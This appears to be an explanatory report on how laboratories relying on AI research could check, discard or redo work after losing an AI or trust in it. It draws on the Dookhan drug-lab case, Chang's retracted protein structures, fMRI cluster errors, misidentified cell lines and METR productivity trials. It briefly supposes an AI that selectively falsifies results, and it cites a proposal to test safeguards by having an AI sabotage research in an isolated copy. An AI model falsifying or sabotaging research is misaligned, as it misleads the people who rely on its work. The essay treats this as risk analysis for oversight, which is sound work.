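For everything except formal proofs, the trusted point moves forward only as fast as people can check the work. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated how far checking could fall behind. He imagined 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time can read about 100 million words a day, so they would need about 10,000 days, or 27 years, to read one day's output.

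This is a rough calculation about a hypothetical laboratory, and most of those tokens would be intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read. But checking takes much longer than reading. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds of results turn out to be sound, as research on other kinds of automation has found.

Mathematics gives some idea of how hard it is to check AI-produced work. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that OpenAI released 719 manuscripts in one month of autumn 2026, and mathematicians have complained that AI-written papers are almost impenetrable. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians examining it intensively took two months to find a critical gap. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize the theorem in Lean, told Anthropic that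 checking AI-generated mathematics is typically "an extremely costly human-led process", though he expects automatic formalization to change that.

A much smaller team can have the same problem. In the worked example, each working day with AI produces what would take the unaided team four days. Computer checks cover 40% of it, which leaves 2.4 days' worth. Checking that remainder takes a quarter as long as redoing it, or 0.6 of a day, so the team would have to spend 60% of its time checking to keep its trusted point up to date. With a speed-up factor of 7 and the other figures unchanged, it could not keep up even if it spent all its time checking.

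If the team spends only a fifth of its time on checking, it can check a third of the new work, even if its output does not fall. If it checks the work in order, its trusted point moves forward one day for every three days of research, so after 300 working days the trusted point is 200 days back. No backup schedule can shorten that gap. The team can reduce the damage by first checking the items that most other work depends on, such as the AI's data-cleaning script, and leaving results that nobody has used yet until later.

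## What happened when a source of research lost its credibility

Whether a laboratory should check doubted work or discard it depends largely on how much of the work would pass the check, which nobody knows in advance. The worked example used invented shares, but four past cases provide some real figures and show why such figures can be hard to get. In each case, many people relied for years on a chemist, a computer program, a statistical method or a supply of cells that turned out to be unreliable.

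| Source | Time to discovery | Work in doubt | Share rejected | Effort of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie Dookhan's drug tests | 7½ years after she was hired | At first 40,000 cases, later just under 22,000 | About 98% of the 22,000 | More than four years of court work |
| Geoffrey Chang's protein structures | 5 years | 5 papers | All 5 | About a year to publish corrected structures |
| Brain-imaging software | More than a decade | At first 40,000 papers, later 3,500 to 15,000 | Unknown | Few analyses can be redone |
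| Misidentified cell lines | 16 years for the first large exposure | About 33,000 papers | Unknown, but small | Mostly not attempted |

### Drug tests in Massachusetts

Annie Dookhan became a chemist at a Massachusetts state drug laboratory in November 2003. She identified substances that the police had seized, and prosecutors used her signed certificates as evidence. In June 2011 she broke the rules for handling 90 samples and forged the paperwork, according to an internal inquiry by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health. The full problem emerged only after the state police took over the laboratory in July 2012.

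Dookhan confessed that August. For two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017). At least a few times she had turned a negative sample into a positive one.

She also said that she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The court therefore presumed misconduct in every case where she had signed the certificate before the defendant pleaded guilty or was convicted, so defendants did not have to prove a fault in their own tests. In the terms used for AI-assisted research, the trusted point was the day she started work, about five years before the period in which, by her own admission, she skipped tests.

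At first the courts tried to handle the cases one at a time. They held special sessions and brought in five retired judges, but by 2016 more than 20,000 defendants had still not asked for relief. In January 2017 the Supreme Judicial Court gave prosecutors 90 days to review every case and drop those they could not or would not retry. To keep a conviction, prosecutors had to re-verify it in the strict sense, by certifying that they could prove what the substance was without Dookhan's work, for example by testing it again.

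Prosecutors kept fewer than 500 of just under 22,000 cases, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017). The court announced in *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) that it had dismissed the other 21,587.

Prosecutors had little reason to retry even a strong case, so the 98% figure does not mean that 98% of the tests were wrong. By one analysis, about 62% of the convictions were for possession alone, and nearly all the defendants had already served their sentences.

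Retesting suggests that most of the laboratory's results were right. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016) reports that an outside laboratory retested 609 samples whose original tests had given inconsistent results. It found the reported substance in 551 of them, and the reported substance plus others in 34 more. It found a different controlled substance or none in 18, and could not fully confirm the original result in six. The samples came from all of Hinton's chemists, so the retests do not measure Dookhan's own error rate.

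### Five protein structures

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California published five papers on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE. The group used X-ray crystallography, which determines the positions of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays. Many of the measurements come in pairs, and small differences within each pair help distinguish a structure from its mirror image.

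The group converted its data with an in-house program that swapped the two values in each pair. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that this led to mirror-image maps of the proteins. The group then fitted ordinary protein models into those maps and connected some of the parts in the wrong order.

Jeffrey made the same swap in two data sets from other proteins and found that the usual quality statistics barely changed. The error would have been hard to miss in a sharp map, but Chang's maps were too coarse to show it clearly. Chang told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that he had considered the software's interpretation as trustworthy as a social security number.

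There were other warning signs. The first model of MsbA fitted the data poorly, which the group attributed to disorder in the crystal. The group improved the fit by using 16 copies of the model at once, a method that can make a wrong structure look better. Its structures of EmrE also differed completely from one that other researchers had published in 2003, according to *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009). *Structures of ABC transporters* recounts that serious doubts about MsbA arose in 2006, when another group published the structure of a related protein.

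Chang's group retracted all five papers and published corrected structures in late 2007. Checking the old models atom by atom would have saved little, since almost every atom was in the wrong place. But when Jeffrey replaced one model with its mirror image, many of its larger features lined up with the correct structure. A laboratory that knows exactly what a fault did can sometimes undo part of the damage.

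### Brain-imaging software

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain become more active during a task. Researchers test thousands of small volumes of the brain, so some will look active by chance. A common safeguard is to select the volumes that pass a first threshold, then count only clusters of them too large to be a coincidence.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this safeguard on scans of resting people. They ran three million analyses on random groups of these scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any activity linked to the supposed task was a false positive. The software should have reported a false cluster in 5% of analyses, but in the worst settings it did so in up to 70%.

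When studies have a 70% chance of reporting at least one false cluster, the share of reported clusters that are false can be much lower. Suppose 100 studies each find nine real clusters, and 70 of them also find one false cluster. Then 70% of the studies contain an error, but only 70 of the 970 clusters, or about 7%, are false.

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the number of fMRI studies in existence. In August 2016 the journal printed *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure*, which withdrew that figure. Nichols had estimated on his research group's blog, NISOX (2016), that about 15,000 papers had used the cluster method with a correction for multiple tests, about 3,500 of them with the riskiest threshold. He warned that his samples of the literature might be fragile.

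Nobody knows how many of the 3,500 papers reached a wrong conclusion. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson wrote that poor archiving and data sharing made it unlikely that anyone could redo the problematic analyses. According to an expert comment published by Alzforum, many results from the previous 15 years had since been replicated. The comment expressed more concern about roughly 13,000 papers that had made no correction for multiple tests.

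The discovery took longer than the paper's date suggests. The same researchers had reported similar results years earlier, according to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, but few people outside the field had noticed.

### Misidentified cell lines

A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories grow, share and study for decades. The first human line to grow indefinitely, HeLa, came from a cervical cancer in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. In 1967 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that they had taken over 18 other lines (Weiskirchen, 2026, *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*). Researchers who thought they were studying intestinal or liver cells had been studying cervical cancer cells.

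In *The ghosts of HeLa* (2017), Horbach and Halffman searched for papers that had used any of 451 misidentified cell lines with no known genuine stock. They found 32,755, just under 0.8% of all papers on cells. Up to a tenth of these may have been included by mistake, but the search also missed papers that name their cells only in the full text. Other researchers had cited the affected papers more than 500,000 times.

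Journals have corrected or retracted few of the papers based on misidentified cells, and Horbach and Halffman advise against retracting them all. Nearly all the errors were honest, and some researchers had written more than a hundred of the papers. Much of the data may be sound once readers know which cells it describes. Horbach and Halffman recommend attaching a notice of the cells' real identity to each paper, and retracting only papers whose conclusions are seriously wrong and could do harm.

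### How estimates of the damage changed

The first estimate was badly wrong in at least three of the four cases. In Massachusetts, the estimate rose and then fell. The internal inquiry began with 90 samples. A later letter from civil liberties campaigners, attached to an affidavit by Segal (2016), put the number at 34,000 cases, and an official task force raised it to about 40,000. CommonWealth Beacon's *Casualties of war* reported that some defence lawyers thought the courts could throw out as many as 190,000 cases that the laboratory handled while Dookhan worked there. The number fell to about 24,500 when officials listed only the cases that ended in a conviction or a similar outcome, and to below 22,000 when they removed, among others, defendants who had pleaded guilty before she signed anything.

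In brain imaging, the number of papers in question fell from 40,000 to the 3,500 at greatest risk. The number of cell lines known to be contaminated rose from 18 in 1967 to 451 in Horbach and Halffman's search. The number changed least in Chang's case, where the related protein cast doubt on his three papers about MsbA and the same fault then invalidated two more about EmrE.

Whether the first estimate is too high or too low seems to depend on what people count. A count of everything the source touched tends to fall as people rule work out, while a count of the faults found so far tends to rise as they find more. A laboratory that loses trust in an AI could therefore report both numbers on the first day. Suppose it has confirmed faults in 12 experiments, and the AI has worked on 900 since the last independent check. The true number of faulty experiments probably lies between 12 and 900, and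 the laboratory would be unwise to plan around either figure alone.

### Whether sorting costs more than discarding

Massachusetts is the clearest example of sorting that took too much time and money. After more than four years of handling cases individually, the courts still had most of them to resolve, and prosecutors then dropped nearly all of them within 90 days. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General retested only a selection of samples because retesting every one would have been "prohibitively expensive". Even that took 18 months and the cooperation of 96 police departments. The office's whole investigation lasted 39 months and covered 3.5 million scanned pages, according to its *Summary of the Methodology for the Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (2021).

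The costs are harder to divide between sorting and discarding. The state had spent $7.6 million by the time of the Boston Bar Association's *Getting It Right*, and prosecutors said they would need almost $13 million, according to WBUR (2012). Discarding also cost money. The New Bedford Light's *Wrongfully convicted drug defendants await possible $10M payback* reported that the state owed defendants about $10 million in fines and fees, and that officials had needed more than two years to work out what each person had paid. That settlement would bring the total cost to more than $40 million, including the cost of a second scandal involving another chemist, Sonja Farak.

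The retests suggest a high pass rate, which on its own would favour checking the cases over discarding them. Prosecutors discarded them anyway because they had little to gain from keeping old possession convictions, and a missed error would have left an innocent person with a criminal record. A laboratory has more to gain from keeping a sound result, so it should not expect to discard 98% of its work.

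The other cases give this pattern less support. Chang's group had nothing worth sorting, because the same program had spoiled all five papers. In brain imaging, researchers mostly could not sort the old analyses, but they did not discard them. Confidence in many findings came from new experiments that reached the same result.

Weiskirchen reports that a genetic test can identify a cell culture in half a day for less than €40. The test cannot show whether a paper's conclusions depended on the cells being correctly identified, so someone has to read each paper to judge that. If an expert needed two hours per paper (an invented figure), reading 32,755 papers would take about 36 person-years.

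Horbach and Halffman's notices are an alternative to both sorting and discarding the affected work. A laboratory could label all of it immediately and check each item only when someone wants to use it. Labelling would take very little effort, and nobody would spend time checking results that no one needed. But this works only if people see the label and act on it.

### How doubtful results live on

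Cell biologists often did neither. In 2001 researchers found that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct line of prostate cancer cells, was identical to an older line called PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31. Twenty had used the cells, and only two of the 22 mentioned the problem. One team had repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3, the same cells under another name, to make sure that the results did not depend on the type of cell.

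Researchers have continued to use misidentified cell lines. *Cell line authentication* (2022) examined 747 submitted manuscripts and found that at least 5.2% of their 4,138 human cell lines were misidentified. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* (2024) found that the number of papers using HeLa-contaminated lines as models of this throat cancer kept increasing after the contamination was announced, as did citations of those papers.

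Chang's structures affected other people's work before he retracted them. Gawrylewski reports in *Retracted structures* that 79 other papers had cited one of the five papers. Jeffrey thinks the first wrong structure also biased how the group read its later maps. Some of the harm would not show up in citations. *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, a blog post that quotes the journal Science, describes a Toronto researcher who struggled to publish results that contradicted the structures.

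In Massachusetts, the doubtful results stayed in people's records. A drug conviction can lead to deportation, bar someone from public housing or many jobs, and lengthen the sentence for a later offence. Prosecutors sent 20,916 letters to tell defendants about Dookhan's misconduct, but 5,767 came back undelivered. The Spanish version translated "vacated", as in a vacated conviction, with a word for moving out of a building. Within about two months of the mailing, defendants had filed only 20 motions for relief.

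The evidence from brain imaging is weaker, because nobody has traced which later research relied on the false clusters. If the old analyses cannot be redone, readers have to judge for themselves whether a paper used a risky threshold.

Announcing a fault therefore does not stop people from relying on the faulty work. A laboratory should probably attach the warning to the data file or program, and have its software block any new experiment that uses the file or program until a person gives permission. If bad results were only listed on a separate page, researchers would have to remember to check it.

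### Where the comparison with AI fails

Each of the four sources affected a limited amount of work, which might not be true of an AI. Dookhan was one of several chemists, and the inspector general found no misconduct by the others that affected the reliability of their tests, so their results could still be used. Chang's program affected one group. If a laboratory uses the same AI in every research line, it may have no comparable work done without it.

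Rival laboratories might not provide an independent comparison either. Chang's error was discovered because another group solved a related structure separately. If both groups had relied on the same AI to process their data, they might have made the same mistake and taken their agreement as confirmation. Dookhan reported results much faster than any other chemist, which was also a warning sign, but nobody would be suspicious of an AI for working faster than people.

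A laboratory could find it much easier to reconstruct what an AI did than what happened in these cases. Dookhan forged entries in the evidence log, the source code of Chang's program was unavailable, and many brain-imaging groups had not archived their data properly. Automatic logs of an AI's work could avoid these problems if the laboratory stores them where the AI cannot change them. With such logs, people could have rerun Chang's faulty step in an afternoon, although they would still have needed a reason to suspect it.

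AI faults may also be more systematic than Dookhan's. Her misconduct varied from sample to sample, so investigators who found one false result learned little about the next. Chang's program made the same mistake every time, so anyone who understood it could predict which results it had affected. A consistent fault in an AI would be similarly easy to trace, but an AI that falsified results selectively would leave a laboratory in much the same position as the Massachusetts courts.

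Other AI models could do much of the sorting. At a minute per page, one person would need more than 30 working years to read the 3.5 million pages from the drug laboratory, while a group of AI agents might do it in days. This could make it worthwhile to check work that people would once have discarded. An AI laboratory using these models would have to allow for errors they share with the AI in doubt. The models also could not speed up every step. The drug samples had to travel from 96 police departments to a laboratory with the right instruments, and some samples no longer existed. If an AI-led experiment took three months, repeating it could still take three months, no matter how quickly another AI read the logs.

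## Why both quantities are hard to measure in open-ended research

A bank can measure how well it recovers from an outage by counting payments. It knows how many it handles on an ordinary Friday, so it can see when the count climbs back above half that number. It can also switch the system off deliberately next quarter to test whether its recovery has improved.

A research team working on an open question can rarely measure either quantity. Suppose five people are trying to prove why one way of training AI models makes them more reliable than another. In a year of work with AI, they produced three results: a proof for a simple case in March, a counterexample in July that disproved their main conjecture, and a proof of a weaker conjecture in November. They spent the rest of the year on reading, failed attempts and discussion. If the team lost its AI tomorrow, nobody could easily say how much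 output the team had lost or when it had got that output back.

The recovery point has the same difficulty. A bank that loses five minutes of data can count the payments it lost. If the theory project had to go back to June, it would lose two results and every decision the team based on them, and there is no obvious way to add those up.

### Two missing baselines

The bank's normal output is an average over many similar days, but the theory project averages only one result every 83 working days. If results arrive at random at that rate, the team has a 79% chance of finishing nothing in any given four weeks. A month without results after losing the AI would therefore be almost no evidence of trouble. A year without results would be better evidence, since the chance of that is 5% at the normal rate and 47% at a quarter of it. But few laboratories could wait a year to learn whether they had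 recovered.

Normal output also changes as AI improves. Suppose a team produces 0.25 units a day unaided and one unit with AI, and its laboratory sets the minimum acceptable level at 20% of normal. A better model then raises the team's output with AI to 1.5 units. The team can still produce 0.25 units unaided, but that is now only 17% of normal, so it would fail a target it could have met before the model improved.

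A laboratory also needs to know what the same people would produce today without AI, because the speed-up factor depends on it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure this for experienced open-source programmers. Its 2025 trial, which used tools now long out of date, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment with newer tools that August, but explained the following February why the new results were unreliable (METR, 2026).

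Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. But more developers refused to take part than before, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

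Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and four with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, so the speed-up factor is about 2.2. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the remaining eight take 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, and the factor appears to be 1.25.

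Among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures likely to be lower bounds on the time saved by the people it studied. The developers and tasks missing from the data were probably the ones for which AI made the most difference. METR still collected data on more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) went too far in reporting that METR had been unable to repeat its study.

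METR found it hard to measure time as well. Some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something unrelated while they waited. Suppose a task would take six hours by hand, but with an agent it takes ten minutes of the developer's attention and three hours of waiting. AI made the task about twice as fast if the waiting counts, and 36 times as fast if it doesn't. For someone running several agents at once, neither figure measures how much more work gets done in a day.

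Unlike METR, a laboratory can tell its staff to work without AI and pay them their usual salaries. It would still have to choose the tasks itself, or its researchers could hold back the hard ones, as METR's volunteers did.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. According to The Next Web, developers told METR in a May 2026 survey that AI made them twice as valuable to their organizations. In the 2025 trial, developers had also said that AI made them more productive, but it had slowed them down.

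### Activity and output

Planners can measure a bank's recovery by counting payments, because payments are what customers want, but most of what a laboratory can count is an intermediate step.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far AI's gains carry through from one step to the next. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools fell into three generations: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

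With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Lines of code rose to more than 17 times their former number.

The last column below shows what would remain without AI if losing the tools simply reversed these gains:

| What is counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | Unaided output, as a share of output with AI |
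|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 36% |
| Projects | 1.5 | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77% |

If a laboratory with a minimum acceptable level of 20% counted lines of code, it would conclude that its people could never recover. If the same laboratory, with the same people and tools, counted releases, it would find that its people were far above the minimum once they were back at full unaided speed.

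Releases are closer to what a laboratory cares about, but they are still an intermediate measure. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review and release what AI writes, and this limits the whole process. They estimate that AI's output and later human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all.) A simplified version of their model, with one stage of coding and one of human review, looks like this:

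output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code, H is the amount of human review, and both equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are invented. If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%.

The same formula gives a much worse result when the AI disappears. Suppose the team is so out of practice that it writes code at a fifth of its pre-AI rate. Coding then becomes the bottleneck, and output falls to about 0.25 of its pre-AI level. A team that gained only 24% from its AI would lose about 80% of its output, so the speed-up factor of working with the AI rather than without it would be nearly 5. Whether people lose that much practice is unknown, but the example shows why a laboratory can't work out its loss from its gain when it adopted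 AI.

The GitHub figures come from software, the field where people have taken AI furthest, and Demirer and colleagues warn that they may not apply elsewhere. The gap between activity and output might be even wider in a theory project. An AI could prove 50 small theorems a day that nobody uses, while one short counterexample could change the team's work for the rest of the year.

People also change their behaviour when their work is measured. The Next Web reported that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees ran agents excessively to raise their rank. A team that knew its recovery would be judged by the number of experiments it ran could run many small, safe ones.

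### The disputed speed-up factor

Even a laboratory with excellent internal records may struggle to say how much AI speeds up its research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work were being automated while people remained involved.

iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the evidence. AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. Google DeepMind had surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and it had tracked the progress of its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon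 itself scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different impression in an interview at the end of November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that he saw it as driving the models' recent leap.

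The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The index did rise faster, and an increase that is not statistically significant may still be real. The report appeared more than a month before the interview, which covered four Gemini 4 models, not just Argon. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement only part of the credit and attributed much of the gain to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier. "Major factor" is also too imprecise to check against an index.

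Neither statement gives the speed-up factor a recovery plan needs, which compares a laboratory's progress now with its progress after losing its AI. Acceleration instead compares current progress with past progress. A laboratory could show no acceleration and still have a high speed-up factor if AI had taken over work that its people used to do and could no longer do quickly.

The uncertainty has large effects on a recovery plan. The 120 days of unaided work in the earlier example assumed a speed-up factor of 4. Factors of 2 and 8 give very different plans:

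| Speed-up factor | Days to redo all work since the trusted point | Days to check the doubted work first and redo what fails | Recovery time in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 120 | 42 | 50 |
| 8 | 240 | 84 | Never |

(All other figures stay as they were, including the minimum acceptable level of 0.20 units a day.)

The amount of work to redo is proportional to the factor, so if a laboratory's estimate of the factor is off by half, its estimate of that work is too. Recovery time is more sensitive to the factor. With a factor of 8, the team could produce at most 0.125 units a day unaided, so it would never recover.

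### When the work has resumed

A bank's recovery ends at the minute the payment count passes the minimum, but the theory project's recovery has several possible end points, which could be months apart.

Suppose that on day 1 all five people start working full-time without AI. On day 12 they finish a proof that the AI had almost completed. By day 45 they can explain the whole argument and have an idea for extending it, and on day 170 they prove something new. The recovery time is one day if resumption means that people are working on the question, but 170 days if it means a new result that does not rely on the AI's unfinished work.

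Day 45 is probably the most useful answer, because that is when the team can make sensible decisions about the research again. But someone has to judge when the team has reached that point. An expert from another team could question the researchers every week and ask them to propose and defend a next step. Two experts might disagree, and if their dates differ by three weeks, so does the recovery time. The laboratory could reduce this problem by writing the questions before the exercise starts and having the same experts judge every team.

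Quality can also slip without anyone deciding to lower it. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. A payment either arrives or doesn't, but a researcher working without AI can finish an experiment sooner by skipping a control, which would make the team appear to recover early.

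In some laboratories, losing the coding agents would not stop all the work. According to iXBT, people at Google DeepMind still lead in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong. Without the agents, they could keep choosing directions, but untested ideas would soon pile up. A single recovery time for the whole research line would hide the fact that some of the work continued throughout while the rest took months to restart.

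### Exercises that end too soon

A bank that can restore its payment system in six hours can run a recovery exercise on a Sunday. A laboratory might need ten weeks to recover, and few managers would agree to stop using AI for that long just to measure its recovery time. Most laboratory exercises would therefore end before some teams had recovered.

Suppose a laboratory runs five exercises of ten working days each. One team recovers on day 4, another on day 7, and the other three have not recovered by the end. A manager might report the average of the two known times, 5.5 days, as the laboratory's recovery time.

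That average leaves out the three slowest teams. In order, the five recovery times are 4 days, 7 days and three unknown values above 10 days, so the median is more than 10 days. Even if all three slow teams had recovered the moment the exercise ended, the average would be 8.2 days.

Statisticians have methods for data like these, which they also use in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. The simplest method divides the total time that teams spent trying to recover (4 + 7 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 41 days) by the number of recoveries. This gives an average recovery time of 20.5 days, nearly four times the naive figure. With only two recoveries, though, the plausible range is about 6 to 170 days.

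This method also assumes that a team is equally likely to recover on any day, which is wrong for research. Teams first have to read the earlier work and rebuild their tools, so almost none recover in the first few days, and many might recover in the sixth or seventh week. In the worked example, where recovery takes 50 days, every ten-day exercise would end while the team was still reading. The laboratory could learn that recovery takes more than ten days, but not whether it takes 20 or 200. It would learn more by extending one exercise to three months than by running five more short ones.

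METR's experiment had a similar problem. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. An average over finished tasks leaves out the ones people gave up on, which would likely have taken longest. The laboratory should record the time spent on every unfinished task as a minimum.

### Exercises that change the people

A bank can repeat the same recovery exercise because switching off its computers leaves the system much the same for the next attempt, even though its engineers learn from each one.

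Researchers who have gone through an exercise understand their research line better, and they can't deliberately forget what they learned. In the worked example, reading in and rebuilding the tools take 25 of the 50 days. Suppose the team repeats the exercise a month later, when reading in takes only 3 days and the rebuilt tools are still there. Recovery would take 28 days instead of 50, before counting any extra skill the team had kept.

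The exercises would leave the laboratory better prepared, which is a good reason to hold them, but neither figure would then describe it well. The 50-day figure dates from before the team had practised, and the 28-day figure will be out of date once the AI has added another year of work that nobody has read. Neither figure would apply to a neighbouring team that had never taken part.

One solution is to use each team only once and compare different teams. The laboratory could randomly choose which teams to test first and which to test later. It would need many teams, because research lines differ so much that one slow recovery might be due to a hard subject. METR considered a similar design, in which each developer would do either all of their tasks with AI or none, but noted that this would make an effect harder to detect and that even more developers might refuse to take part.

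Warning people about an exercise changes the result. A team that knows it will lose its AI on Monday can spend Friday asking it for summaries and plans. A surprise exercise avoids this, but after enough of them people will sensibly start preparing for the next one.

A loss of trust is harder still to rehearse, because people who know that the AI is sound have little reason to search its past work carefully. The laboratory could instead plant 20 faults in a copy of a research line and ask people to find them without AI. If they found 15, the laboratory would know that its checks miss about a quarter of faults like those. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a related test, in which an organization tells an AI to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its systems and counts how often its safeguards detect it.

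Real faults might be harder to find than planted ones, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it. Chan and colleagues also caution that an AI told to cause trouble may behave differently from one in ordinary use.

### Timing the replication of a known result

Many of these problems are smaller when people work toward a result that someone already has. The laboratory can give researchers who don't know the answer the question and the materials that existed before the AI began, then time how long they take to reach the result unaided. Everyone knows what counts as finished, and several groups can attempt the same problem, so the laboratory gets a range of times.

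METR is considering giving developers a fixed task to do with or without AI, which would stop them from holding back the tasks they least want to do by hand. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. One existing set of tasks is PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate published machine-learning papers. Once researchers have measured how well human experts do on a set of tasks, comparing an AI with them takes little extra work. But Chan and colleagues stress that such comparisons depend on how skilled the people are, and that human results are harder to reproduce than an AI's.

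The obvious candidate for the theory project is the proof from November. If the team and its AI needed 20 working days to prove the weaker conjecture once they had thought of it, and a group without AI would need 70, the speed-up factor for that proof is 3.5.

Replication leaves out most of what happened between July and November. The original team first had to realize that its old conjecture couldn't be fixed, try several replacements and choose one worth proving. If that took 60 days, replication tests only the last quarter of the work. The second group also knows that a proof exists, so it won't spend a month wondering whether the conjecture is false. Replication therefore probably underestimates the time needed for research with an unknown answer, and it can't show whether people would have asked the right question.

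Some of the group may also have heard about the result in a seminar or read the paper. A laboratory can reduce this risk by using very recent or unpublished work.

### Re-verifying a random sample

For the recovery point, a laboratory can estimate how much of its AI-produced work is sound without checking all of it. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of AI-produced code and analyses that prove defective, and comparing closely reviewed work with barely reviewed work. They expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight, because someone has to label each output and track it over time.

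The laboratory with 900 experiments in doubt and 12 confirmed faults could pick 60 of the 900 at random and have people check them without the doubted AI. If six fail, the best estimate is that 10% of the 900, or about 90 experiments, are faulty. The plausible range is roughly 35 to 185, which is wide but much narrower than 12 to 900.

The sample also shows how long a check takes compared with redoing an experiment. With that figure and the share of outputs that pass, the laboratory can decide whether to check the rest or discard it. The laboratory could sample a few outputs every month before anything goes wrong, so that it has its own figures ready if it loses trust in the AI.

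People checking a sample can only count the faults they recognize. If a test with planted faults had shown that the checkers miss a quarter of them, the six failures would imply about eight faulty experiments in the sample, or 13%. This correction still assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

Random sampling also treats every experiment as equally important. Even if 200 later experiments depend on one early result, a sample of 60 has less than a 7% chance of including it. Sampling therefore does not replace checking the most heavily used work first.

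### Ranges for different kinds of work

A single speed-up factor for a whole laboratory would hide large differences between kinds of work. In August, METR (2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery in several public records. It found a clear change in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, but none in the records for improving algorithms, such as competitions to train small models as quickly as possible, even though AI had helped with some of the entries. METR called this somewhat puzzling, since other researchers had reported that AI could easily improve on the best known solutions to such problems.

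These records show whether discovery has sped up overall, not how people would cope without AI. They do suggest that a laboratory should estimate each kind of work separately and give a range for each. Suppose the 30 days since the trusted point in the worked example consisted of these activities:

| Kind of work | Days with AI | Speed-up factor | Days unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 15 | 3 to 10 | 45 to 150 |
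| Analysing results | 10 | 2 to 4 | 20 to 40 |
| Choosing what to study | 5 | 1 to 1.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| Total | 30 | | 70 to 197.5 |

The factors are invented. The single figure of 120 days lies inside the range, but the range shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the code, so a laboratory wanting a better estimate should time its programmers first.

The table depends on people being able to say how they divided those 30 days, which METR's experience with several agents at once makes doubtful. Adding the rows also works only if each kind of work can go ahead when the team is ready for it. If analysts can't study the results until the code is rewritten, they may wait for weeks, and no row includes that time.

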